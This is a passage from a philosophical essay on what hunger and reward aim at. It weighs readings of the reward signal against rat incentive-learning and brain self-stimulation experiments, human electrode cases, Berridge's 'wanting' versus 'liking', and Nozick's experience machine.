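Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes how a fixed innate system could come to reward something as specific as a football team, the Detroit Lions. A child may be born disposed to find certain things rewarding, such as displays of athleticism and the company of a parent and friends. Through a process Sripada calls attachment, the team that keeps turning up alongside these things becomes a "reward object", and its fortunes then produce reward signals directly. This would ease de Font-Reaulx's worry about mismatch, because a simple signal can have a sophisticated object.

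Sripada doesn't discuss hunger, but the idea extends to it naturally. The innate basis might be sweetness, warmth and nutrients in the gut, and the reward object might be the porridge someone's grandmother made. A person attached to that porridge would want the porridge, not the reward signal, much as a fan wants the Lions to win. This is close to a weak constitutive reading, though experience helps determine which food the reward system favours.

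Sripada rejects the idea that reward is only a cause. He says the reward function establishes what matters to an agent, and that an agent can't learn a new reward function, because learning means improving by some standard and the reward function is that standard. An agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes might choose grapes by accident or because it has mistaken one path for another, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently. Sripada concludes that such agents aren't truly responsible for what they do, and that if humans are built this way, neither are we.

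Byrnes's example of a person who refuses a drug tests Sripada's view. If refusing brings more reward in the long run, the example fits his view. If it brings less, he has to say that the refuser's value estimates are wrong and that the refuser is making a mistake by their own standard. Byrnes would say that the refuser is getting what they want, and that their wants have diverged from the reward function. They disagree about whether the innate reward function or the learned value function represents the person's goals, not about what the person does.

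### Could an eater choose what counts as reward?

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, drops the assumption that the reward function is fixed. His agent picks a goal state, and reward is 1 when it reaches that state and 0 otherwise. It picks goals by a higher-order standard, which he calls a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own condition. The one he studies is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors the agent can expect on the way to a goal:

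δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Each δ contains the estimated value of the next state minus the estimated value of the present one. If the agent holds its estimates fixed while it adds up the errors, every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

expected prediction error = *V* − *V̂*

where *V* is the value the agent would really get by pursuing the goal and *V̂* is its estimate beforehand. The agent therefore prefers goals that will turn out better than it thinks.

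Gershman adds a weight α for ordinary value, so that an agent can still care about good things it fully expects. The combined score is *V* − (1 − α)*V̂*. Here it is for three breakfasts that a hungry person might decide to make, with invented values:

| Goal | *V* | *V̂* | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual porridge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
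| A first loaf of bread | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| A soufflé, almost certain to fail | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

The person bakes bread when α is 0 or 0.5 and makes porridge when α is 0.8. The model suits curiosity and play, where people lose interest in what they have mastered and avoid what they can't do. Gershman cites experiments in which young children took a pencil within easy reach when asked to fetch one, but preferred a pencil they had to jump for when asked to play a game of getting one.

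Hunger is a harder case. Gershman cites the finding that people enjoy a food less as they keep eating it, which fits the idea that reaching a goal removes its appeal. But porridge is appealing again the next morning because the eater's body has changed, even though they have learned nothing overnight that would make the porridge surprising. A person whose α was close to 0 would have almost no reason to eat a breakfast they could predict perfectly, however hungry they were.

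Gershman could represent hunger as part of the state, either inside the agent or, by redrawing the boundary, in its environment. He notes that any model like his can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a larger set of states, and he wants a subjective function that works however the modeller treats hunger. That flexibility is useful for engineering but less helpful for working out what hunger aims at, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether hunger belongs to the agent that has the goal or to its environment.

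Gershman argues that an agent that chooses its own rewards wouldn't benefit from making everything rewarding, because once it expected reward everywhere, its prediction errors would fall to zero. It could keep the errors large by learning more slowly, but it would then lose ordinary value. He adds that an animal that enjoyed being eaten wouldn't survive for long.

Gershman says that the framework isn't yet a fully worked-out algorithm. Sripada objects that even a complete algorithm would only move the fixed point up a level, because the agent wouldn't have chosen the higher-order function it uses to choose its reward functions. A person who could decide what to find rewarding would still decide by a standard they were born with, and the same dispute could arise over whether that standard defines their goal, indicates it or merely causes it.

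## Does a needy animal want what it needs before it has tasted it in that state?

Suppose someone has only ever eaten porridge after large lunches, and one morning wakes up very hungry with porridge in the cupboard. If hunger makes porridge a goal, they should go to the cupboard straight away. If hunger only makes porridge more rewarding to eat, they may ignore it until they have had a bowl while hungry. This is hard to test on people because adults have eaten while hungry since infancy. Psychologists have tested it on rats with unfamiliar foods and drinks, and two sets of results seem to conflict.

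### What sugar water is worth to a thirsty rat

In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. Because neither action delivered anything, the rats had to rely on what they already knew.

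According to *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992), thirsty rats favoured an action that used to bring sugar water over one that used to bring dry pellets only if they had earlier consumed both rewards while thirsty. Without that experience, it made no difference which reward an action had brought, even though sugar water helps with thirst and dry pellets don't. Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step incentive learning, which means learning how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

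Balleine found the same in 1992 when he changed only how hungry the rats were. Rats that had learned to press for pellets while hungry pressed just as much when full, unless they had already eaten the pellets while full. Rats that had learned while full did not press more when hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets while hungry.

Lopez and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments with thirst. They gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, half of them while thirsty and half after free access to water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. For the test, the researchers kept half of each group thirsty and let the other half drink their fill. The table gives each group's presses as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

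| First had the drink when | Tested when | Presses with no drink available | Presses once the lever worked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

The rats in the second row didn't need the drink but pressed as much as they had in training. They pressed more than the thirsty rats, which neither theory predicts, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Once the lever worked again and the rats could taste the drink, the two groups that weren't thirsty pressed less than the two that were. So the drink had become less rewarding, and the rats in the second row had to taste it to learn that.

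In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained 28 rats to press a lever for a drink while they weren't thirsty, then tested them with the lever no longer delivering it. Thirst increased their pressing only if they had already had the drink while thirsty. Once the lever worked again, thirsty rats pressed at similar rates with or without that experience, so it hadn't simply made the drink more attractive in general.

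*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports the same result for hungry rats and food pellets, but the size of the effect depended on how long the rats had trained. After a great deal of training, rats tend to keep pressing the lever regardless of how much they now value the food. A shift from thirst to hunger can change lever pressing even when rats have had no separate chance to taste the food while hungry, perhaps because thirsty rats eat less and are already a little hungry when they train.

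### The lever and the flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiment, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap over the food tray to get food. Hunger affected these two actions differently. Some rats were trained while hungry and tested while full, without ever having eaten the pellets while full. They kept pressing the lever but didn't push open the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed the lever slowly but pushed open the flap often.

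The smell of food behind the flap might explain this. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1995 study that removed the flap. Rats instead had to use a lever and a chain, one after the other, to earn a pellet, and neither smelled of food. When the rats had filled up on their ordinary food, they cut back on the second action, but they cut back on the first only after eating the pellets while full.

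The 2005 experiments found this pattern with illness instead of fullness. Sixteen thirsty rats performed two actions in sequence to earn sugar water. Immediately after the session, the researchers injected half of the rats with a drug that causes sickness. They injected the other half six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the sickness with the sugar water. In a test without sugar water the next day, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again after the illness made rats perform the first action less but had no effect on the second.

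Balleine and colleagues think this may explain why Robert Rescorla found in the early 1990s that a single illness reduced lever pressing without the animals tasting the food again. His chambers had no flap, so lever pressing was closer to the food.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes retells a similar story about Dickinson himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and threw up that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

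### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied 12 rats that had never been seriously short of salt. From time to time, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third. Pressing the levers did not affect what the rat received.

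The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar water.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared while they were low on sodium. They sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it, and pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. When the researchers later gave them the salt water, they made the facial movements that rats make to pleasant tastes about 40 times as often as before. But they had approached the lever before they could discover that the taste was now pleasant. Five days later, when their sodium was back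 to normal, the lever had lost most of its appeal.

The rats were attracted to the lever without any new taste of salt, but a temporal-difference learner that stored a single value for the lever would need new tastes to change that value. Suppose the value is −1, salt now brings a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The value rises to 0 after one taste and 0.5 after two, so the lever becomes attractive only after the second.

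Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model in which the brain recalculates a cue's pull each time the animal meets it:

pull of the cue = *r* + log κ + γ*V*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned, and κ represents the current state of the brain's motivational systems. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so the pull depends only on what the animal has learned. If *r* is −1 and κ rises to 20, whose logarithm is about 3, the pull is about −1 + 3 = 2, provided nothing further follows.

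The equation gives the right result for the salt lever, but if κ were the same for every cue, it would also make the third lever attractive. So κ has to depend on what the cue predicts. Robinson and Berridge accept something like this, since they say the rats must have remembered the saltiness that followed the lever, as well as how unpleasant it was.

In a separate group of rats, the researchers looked for Fos, a protein that cells produce after being active. One part of the nucleus accumbens showed about 1,700% more Fos in salt-deprived rats that saw the salt lever than in normal rats. Deprivation without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. *"Wanting" what was never "liked"* (2009) describes earlier recordings by Berridge and others from the ventral pallidum, a nearby region. Its cells fired in response to a cue for sugar but not a cue for intense salt. They began firing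 to the salt cue the first time the rats met it while short of salt.

Dopamine seems important for this kind of effect. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a reward cue from increasing rats' approach to the reward or their lever pressing.

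The salt-deprived rats may not have been pursuing a goal. In training, the salt water arrived whatever they did, so they had no reason to think that gnawing a metal lever would bring it. The experiment shows that a new need can immediately make a cue attractive. The incentive learning experiments address whether the need also makes an animal work for what it lacks.

### Byrnes's two routes

The usual explanation for the conflict is that the experiments involve different processes. *Motivational control of goal directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) distinguishes two. In the first, cues for a reward motivate an animal directly. The second depends on the animal knowing what its action will bring. A new bodily state affects the first process immediately, but the second only after the animal has experienced the outcome in that state.

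Byrnes thinks the distinction between cues and actions matters more to experimenters than to rats. In his model, an innate system rates thoughts partly on learned predictions of what will follow, and a change in the body can affect behaviour in two ways.

On the first route, the change alters a learned prediction of value. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns that sugar water is good when it is thirsty. Later, when it is thirsty and considers pressing the lever for sugar water, it predicts a high value and presses. Because the prediction is learned, this route works only if the rat has already drunk sugar water while thirsty.

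On the second route, the forecast stays the same but the innate system responds to it differently. The lever makes a rat expect a salty taste whether or not the rat is short of salt. The innate system rates that expectation as bad when the body has enough salt and good when it needs more, so a deprived rat can want salt without ever having tasted it in that state.

Delay may explain why a thirsty rat can't use the second route for sugar water. Byrnes suggests that forecasts of particular bodily events, such as a taste, fade quickly with delay and distraction, while predictions of overall value reach much further ahead. The salt arrived just as its lever withdrew, but a rat that presses for sugar water still has to walk to the tray, open the flap and start drinking.

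Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prediction of value keeps 90% of its strength with each step back from the food, while a forecast of taste keeps 30%. At the lever, three steps from the food, the prediction of value still has 73% of its strength but the forecast of taste has less than 3%, so the innate system has almost nothing to respond to. At the flap, one step from the food, the forecast of taste still has 30% of its strength. This would explain why hunger affected the rat's use of the flap immediately but its use of the lever only after experience.

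Salt and sugar water might also work differently, since a rat's brain could have an innate rule for salt that doesn't apply to unfamiliar sugary drinks. A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas is evidence against this being the whole explanation. In Byrnes's simplified description, some rats had to press a lever for salt water and got plain water free, while others had to press for plain water and got salt water free. The researchers then made the rats short of salt and disconnected the lever. The need for salt increased pressing, but the rats that had pressed for plain water pressed just as often as those that had pressed for salt water. Byrnes's explanation is that being in the chamber made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

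Byrnes admits that his model makes individual results hard to interpret. Shipley and Colwill reported in 1996 that thirsty rats favoured the action that produced sugar water, even though they had never drunk it while thirsty. They had used a weaker solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they tried one. Weak sugar water may taste enough like plain water for the rats to apply what they had learned from drinking water while thirsty. The salt-deprived rats could also have drawn on earlier experience, if they had occasionally eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of salt. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than the second route but doesn't rule it out.

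An experiment could test his account against the usual one by letting rats press a lever that puts salt water directly into their mouths, then making them salt-deficient for the first time. If nearness to the taste is what matters, they should immediately press more. If the difference between cues and actions is what matters, they should press more only after tasting the salt while deficient, unless the lever also acts as a cue.

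### Is hunger a desire?

In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) argues from incentive learning that drives such as hunger influence action in a different way from desires. Matthen reports that the argument relies on Dickinson and Dawson's experiments and that, for Butlin, hunger acts indirectly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding. In outline, the argument seems to be:

1. If an animal desires an outcome and knows that an action brings it, the desire makes the animal more likely to perform the action.
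2. A rat that has learned to press for pellets while full knows that pressing brings pellets.
3. When the rat becomes hungry, it doesn't press more until it has eaten the pellets while hungry.
4. So becoming hungry didn't give the rat a desire for the pellets.
5. What changed its behaviour was learning how rewarding the pellets are to a hungry rat.

On this view, the rat's desire is for pellets and comes from experience. Hunger makes the pellets more rewarding, which lets the rat form or strengthen the desire. The opposite case, in which a full rat keeps pressing, also supports Butlin. The value the rat learned to place on pellets can explain why it presses, but hunger can't.

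Matthen attributes his disagreement with Butlin to the meaning of "derived", and counts hunger as underived because people don't become hungry by reasoning. This doesn't answer the argument above, because Butlin denies that hunger is either a derived or an underived desire, and the rats behave the same way however we define "derived".

The rats' behaviour at the flap gives Matthen a better reply. Hunger made Balleine's rats go through the flap more often, even if they had never eaten the pellets while hungry, just as Matthen's dog eats simply because it is hungry. So hunger does move an animal directly towards food when food is close, as a desire to eat should.

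The lever results are still a problem for one of Matthen's two definitions of desire, by which a desire to eat gives a creature a reason to do what will lead to eating. If that is right, a hungry rat that knows the lever brings food ought to press it. His other definition, by which a desire makes its object rewarding, fits the results better, because a rat that has never eaten the pellets while hungry hasn't had a chance to learn from that reward. But this definition makes hunger something that changes what is rewarding, which is close to Butlin's view of it.

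*Preference vs Aversion* avoids choosing between them by treating hunger and learned preferences as two kinds of motivational state that can conflict. The full rat goes to the lever because of its learned preferences, but stops at the flap because it isn't hungry. The lecture then raises the question of how the two states usually come to align, which incentive learning at least partly answers. If so, there may be no single answer to what the rat wants until it has eaten the food in its present state.

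### What the readings predict

Each reading of reward can explain both experiments, though some need an extra assumption.

| Reading | Why a thirsty rat must first drink the sugar water while thirsty | Why a salt-deprived rat approaches the lever at once |
|---|---|---|
| Strong constitutive | It hasn't learned that sugar water now brings more reward | Its brain can issue or predict reward for a taste it only expects |
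| Weak constitutive | Sugar water is already a goal, but the rat can't yet connect the lever with that goal | Its brain is now set up to reward salt, which makes salt a goal |
| Evidential | It has no evidence of what sugar water is worth in thirst | It has an innate assumption that salt is valuable to a body short of salt |
| Causal | Nothing has yet shaped a tendency to seek sugar water when thirsty | An innate tendency overrides what past reward has shaped |

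The first result fits both readings, because the rats would have to taste the sugar water first whether the signal constituted its value or only indicated it. Dickinson and Balleine describe the rats as learning about a value, which sounds like support for the evidential reading, but an ordinary temporal-difference learner would behave in the same way if its states included thirst. Suppose a rat's estimate for sugar water in thirst starts at 0 and its first drink produces a signal of 2. With a learning rate of 0.8, the estimate rises to 1.6, which is also what the porridge eater reached by treating the same signal as evidence of a hidden value. A learner that treats signals as evidence in this way gives each new drink less weight than the last, but a temporal-difference learner whose learning rate falls in the same way will match it on every drink.

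The salt result doesn't clearly favour the evidential reading, because an innate rule that scores salt by the body's needs would produce the same result without treating any signal as evidence. The rats did raise their estimate of salt without tasting it again, much as a person who learns that a sweetener inflated their reward signal can lower their estimate of the porridge without another bite. But the person has discovered that an earlier signal was misleading. Intense salt really was bad for the rats when they had enough sodium, so their earlier signals were right at the time, and their bodies changed afterwards.

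The experiments are more informative about the causal reading. Another of the 1992 experiments by Lopez and colleagues can't easily be explained by a learner like the one at the street corner, which stored only a preference for turning left or right, although such a learner could explain why full rats keep pressing a lever. Thirty-six rats had one drink while thirsty and another while not thirsty, in cages without a lever or chain. They then learned, while thirsty, to earn one drink with the lever and the other with the chain. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had already tried when not thirsty. They had only ever performed that action while thirsty, so no disappointing reward could have weakened it. They must have combined what they knew about the drink with what they knew about the action. Reward may still have caused them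 to value the drink, but it did more than strengthen or weaken particular movements.

The weak constitutive reading explains the salt case most simply, but its explanation of the sugar water case is more awkward. It implies that a thirsty rat already has sugar water as a goal but does nothing special to get it, much as Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs before she had tried them. Pober's revision avoids this implication because it holds that a rat wants only what its reward system already expects to be rewarding. It can also allow for the salt-deprived rats' behavior if the lever triggered such an expectation when they first saw it. The Fos results are compatible with that, but they show only that cells had been active, not what the activity represented.

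Even if the rats wanted salt before tasting it in their new state, they could have wanted either the salty taste or the sodium, because the lever had predicted both. A liquid that tasted salty but contained no sodium would separate the two, as saccharin separates sweetness from calories.

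## What happens when reward comes without what normally produces it?

A rat has to drink saccharin to taste its sweetness, but an electrode in the brain can produce reward without any food or drink. Suppose a button gave a hungry person the whole reward signal of a good lunch without the lunch, and the person knew how the button worked.

On the strong constitutive reading, pressing the button achieves hunger's ultimate goal. On the weak constitutive reading, the brain has rewarded the press, but hunger's goal was food and the person still hasn't eaten. On the evidential reading, the signal makes pressing look more valuable than it is, so someone who knows the signal's source should discount it, as the porridge eater did after reading about the sweetener. The causal reading predicts only that the person will become more inclined to press.

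### Rats at the lever

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats repeatedly pressed a lever when the only reward was a brief electrical pulse to the brain. In a later review, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that rats pressed a pedal that did nothing about 25 times in the first hour and five or fewer times an hour after that. With the current on, rates ranged from about 200 to 7,000 presses an hour, depending on where the electrode was.

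The rats did more to get stimulation than press a pedal repeatedly in a small box. Olds had hungry rats run a maze with a stimulation pedal at the end. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, but only 12 by the fourth. They had received no stimulation yet that day, so they were running towards something they remembered. In another test, well-fed rats crossed a more painful electrified grid for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would cross to eat.

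*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) reports the best-known result. Rats had only one hour a day to press for food, and brain stimulation was available during the same hour. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

The short hour matters because a rat with more time can press and still eat enough to live. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat press for brain stimulation whenever it liked for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day, and showed no sign of stopping when they ended the test. No rat could live that long without food and water, so this one must have taken breaks to eat and drink.

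A rat that starves itself for stimulation also loses all its future stimulation, so it fails even if its goal is the long-run total of reward. Self-starvation therefore supports the strong constitutive reading only if the rat doesn't foresee starving, or if it discounts the future steeply. With a discount factor of 0.9 per press, a reward 44 presses away counts for only about 1% of an immediate one.

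One early explanation for why rats neglect food for brain stimulation was that the current switched off hunger. Rossi and Stutz (1978) tested this in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* with 16 rats. The rats chose between stimulation and water when thirsty, and between stimulation and food when hungry. Eight almost entirely neglected both food and water. Rossi and Stutz later gave each rat the same pattern of stimulation it had chosen earlier, but with only the food or water lever working. If the current had relieved hunger or thirst, the rats should have pressed less for food or water. They didn't, so the stimulation competed with food and water without satisfying hunger or thirst.

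This is hard to explain if the signal *satisfies* hunger, but it is consistent with the strong constitutive reading. An animal that wants as much reward as possible still has a reason to press for pellets while it is getting free stimulation, because the pellets add to its total reward.

### What does the electrode imitate?

Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, tried to find out which natural signal a rewarding electric current mimics in a rat's brain. Their rats chose between a train of electrical pulses and a squirt of sugar water into the mouth. The sugar water drained out of the stomach through a tube so that the rats didn't fill up.

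One rat chose sugar water over trains of 34 and 38 stimulation pulses, although it worked for those trains when there was no sugar water. It was apparently comparing the two rewards on one scale. Their values also added up, since the researchers had to raise the competing train from 48 pulses to 68 before the rat would give up sugar water combined with stimulation.

The state of the body affected only the value of the tastes. Rats that lacked sodium valued salt water more, but valued stimulation about the same. When the researchers closed the stomach drain, so that about 30 ml of sugar water built up in half an hour, the sugar water lost its appeal and some rats came to dislike it, but the stimulation kept its value. Shizgal and Conover conclude that the current acts at a late stage, after the brain has combined taste and bodily need into a single number.

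That number seems to be the reward *r*, but the current could instead be acting as the prediction error δ, which would have different effects. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the lever's value starts at 0, and a press leads to nothing besides the stimulation. If the current acts as reward, the electrode adds an *r* of 1, whereas if it acts as prediction error, the electrode fixes δ at 1, however well the rat predicts the stimulation.

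| Presses | Lever's value if the electrode adds *r* = 1 | Lever's value if it fixes δ at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 5 |

Shizgal and Conover's rat kept choosing sugar water over weak stimulation, so at the site they used, the current seems to act more like a reward of limited size than like a fixed prediction error (δ). If the current fixed δ, the value of even weak stimulation would keep rising until it exceeded that of any food, which would explain self-starvation.

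Other sites may work differently. Olds found places in the hypothalamus where hunger made rats stimulate themselves more, which suggests that the current there acts before the brain has finished taking the body's state into account. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found cells in monkeys that responded to rewarding stimulation, and to food only when the monkey was hungry.

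None of this refutes the evidential reading. Shizgal and Conover treat the number as the brain's estimate of how much something would contribute to the animal's fitness. They compare their results with an experiment in which stimulating a patch of monkeys' visual cortex changed their judgements about which way dots were moving. Nobody concludes from that experiment that motion is the firing of those cells, or that the cells carry no information about motion. In the same way, a rat could be estimating a value distinct from reward while an electrode pushes the estimate up, and the rat can't correct for the electrode because it has no way of knowing about it.

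The rats' behaviour doesn't support the evidential reading either, because they don't know about the electrode. Human cases are more useful because people do know about it.

### What patients said

Starting in the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into the brains of patients in New Orleans and gave some of them buttons to trigger the stimulation. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, a man known as B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in three hours. Heath reported that B-19 felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth" and protested vigorously when the session ended.

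We should be cautious about this case because Moan and Heath hoped to find the euphoria and sexual motivation they reported in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972). Heath was trying to rid the man of his attraction to men as well as his depression.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath's 1963 report on two patients, concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One man said a button felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and kept pressing in the hope that he would. The other most often stimulated a site that irritated him, because it seemed to bring him close to recalling a memory he could never quite grasp. Frequent pressing can therefore be a sign that the person isn't getting what they are after.

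*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she used it compulsively, sometimes all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. The blog post *woman addicted to brain implant* (2009) quotes the original report's description of "frequent attacks of anxiety" and "virtually complete inactivity" over the two years after the operation. At times she begged her family to keep the control away from her, but she soon demanded it back.

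Electrodes in the brain can produce pleasure. *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a woman who felt a pleasant tingling down her left side during stimulation and began to giggle and joke. But people don't seem to reliably work harder for stimulation that feels more pleasant.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge explains this by separating "wanting", a pull towards a reward or cues for it, from "liking", the pleasure reaction to the reward itself. He uses quotation marks because either can occur without a conscious feeling, and because "wanting" differs from the deliberate wanting involved in planning. He and his colleagues measure "liking" in rats by watching their faces, since rats, like human babies, make different mouth movements in response to sweet and bitter tastes.

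Berridge had expected dopamine to control both the motivation to eat and the enjoyment of food. But when he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats no longer ate on their own but still reacted to sweetness as if they enjoyed it. When they used an electrode to promote dopamine release, rats ate much more without seeming to enjoy the food any more than before.

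"Liking" can change too. Rats' brains contain a few "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre, where an opioid injection can double or triple the pleasure reactions to a taste. The same injection just outside a hotspot can make the rat "want" food more without increasing "liking". Dopamine doesn't increase "liking" even inside a hotspot.

Studies of people have found similar results. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce how much more of a food or drug people say they want, but not how much they say they like it. Among patients with Parkinson's disease who take certain drugs that stimulate those receptors, at least 15% develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, but they don't seem to enjoy the activity more.

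Berridge suspects that many of the "pleasure electrodes" mainly produced "wanting". That fits the case of the anxious woman with the thalamic electrode better than that of B-19. Some patients also developed wants unrelated to the button. When doctors in Cologne first switched on one man's electrode, he remarked that he had never seen the cathedral and decided to go, which he did the next day.

#### Which one is the reward signal?

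Rats will learn to press for stimulation that doesn't seem to increase "liking", so something else must be strengthening the pressing. "Liking" otherwise seems a good candidate for *r*, because it comes with the food, as *r* should, and rises and falls with hunger.

Like dopamine, "wanting" comes too early to be *r*. Berridge treats learning as a third part of reward, separate from "wanting" and "liking", so the signal that drives learning may be neither of them.

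This is a problem for the strong constitutive reading. If the reward signal is whatever strengthens behaviour, the woman with the thalamic electrode was getting what her drives aimed at for hours a day, which is hard to reconcile with her anxiety and her pleas to her family. If the reward signal is "liking", the reading is more believable, but self-stimulation no longer supports it, because many of the animals and patients who worked so hard to stimulate themselves may have been getting little "liking" from it.

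### Does it help to know where the signal comes from?

De Font-Reaulx says that artificial reward is misleading evidence, which we can discount once we know its source, as we can with an optical illusion. A rational agent of the kind he describes wouldn't stimulate its own brain for reward, because it would be deliberately misleading itself about what it was trying to achieve.

The comparison with illusions is apt in one way, because the pull of artificial reward can also persist after you know its cause. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring them changes what you believe about their lengths and how you would cut a piece of wood to match, but the lines still look unequal. The woman with the electrode knew exactly where her sensations came from. That knowledge may have helped her plan against them, by asking her family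 to take the control away, but it didn't remove the pull.

But someone who has measured the lines can cut the wood correctly without a struggle, whereas the woman struggled not to turn the dial and often failed. De Font-Reaulx holds that estimates of value govern motivation directly. So if she was still strongly motivated to turn the dial, then on his account some part of her still estimated its value as high, whatever she thought on reflection.

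He could reply that the part of the brain that learns from reward can't use what she knows about electrodes, just as the visual system can't use a tape measure. That seems plausible and keeps the evidential reading consistent with her case, but it weakens the prediction that people will discount a signal once they know its source. They may discount it only when they plan, and still want it in the moment as much as the strong constitutive reading would predict.

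The strong constitutive reading can also explain her pleas. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024) that addictions and ordinary goals run on the same kind of reward and differ only in timing. An addictive reward is one that people prefer only temporarily, when it is close. This can happen if they discount a reward by dividing its value by 1 plus the delay.

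Suppose turning the dial is worth 4, and an evening with the family, five hours later, is worth 10. When the dial is within reach, it scores 4 and the evening scores 10/6, or about 1.7, so she turns the dial. Ten hours earlier, the dial scores 4/11, or about 0.36, and the evening scores 10/16, or about 0.63, so she asks her family to hide the control. A constant discount factor like γ would never reverse her preference this way. The reversal doesn't require her to conclude at any point that the signal was misleading.

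De Font-Reaulx notes that we regard this sort of behaviour as pathological, citing compulsive doomscrolling as an everyday example. On Ainslie's account we can also call it pathological, because the compulsion interferes with what the person prefers most of the time. So the judgement that something has gone wrong doesn't show that reward is evidence of anything else.

### A lifetime of simulated pleasure

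Philosophers have asked many people about an imaginary form of brain stimulation. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, for life, while you floated in a tank believing they were real. He expected most people to refuse to use it, and thought this showed that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

Most people refuse. When Dan Weijers asked students a version of the question in a study published in 2014, 84% said no. But some of their reasons had little to do with valuing reality, such as worry that the machine might break down or a sense of duty to their families.

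People may also refuse because they prefer the life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation, and that they could stay in it or leave.

| What the students heard about their real life | Chose to stay in the simulation |
|---|---|
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
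| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

About half stayed even when offered a life in Monaco, though nearly all should have left if people cared about reality above everything else. This suggests that people's attachment to their present life explains part of the refusal in Nozick's version. It can't explain all of it, because more than half of the students who were told nothing about their real life still chose to leave the only life they knew.

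Weijers tried to remove the attachment by asking students about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and had enjoyed the machine half more. Slightly more than half of the students thought he should choose the machine. So the intuition that reality is better is much weaker than Nozick supposed, though a large minority still chose reality for the stranger even though it would feel worse.

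These refusals count against the strong constitutive reading because it is the only one on which the machine would provide everything a person ultimately wants. On the weak constitutive reading, people want food, friends and so on, and the machine provides none of them. On the evidential reading, the machine provides false evidence of value. On the causal reading, past rewards have caused people to want real things. All three imply that many people will refuse, so the surveys can't help us choose among them.

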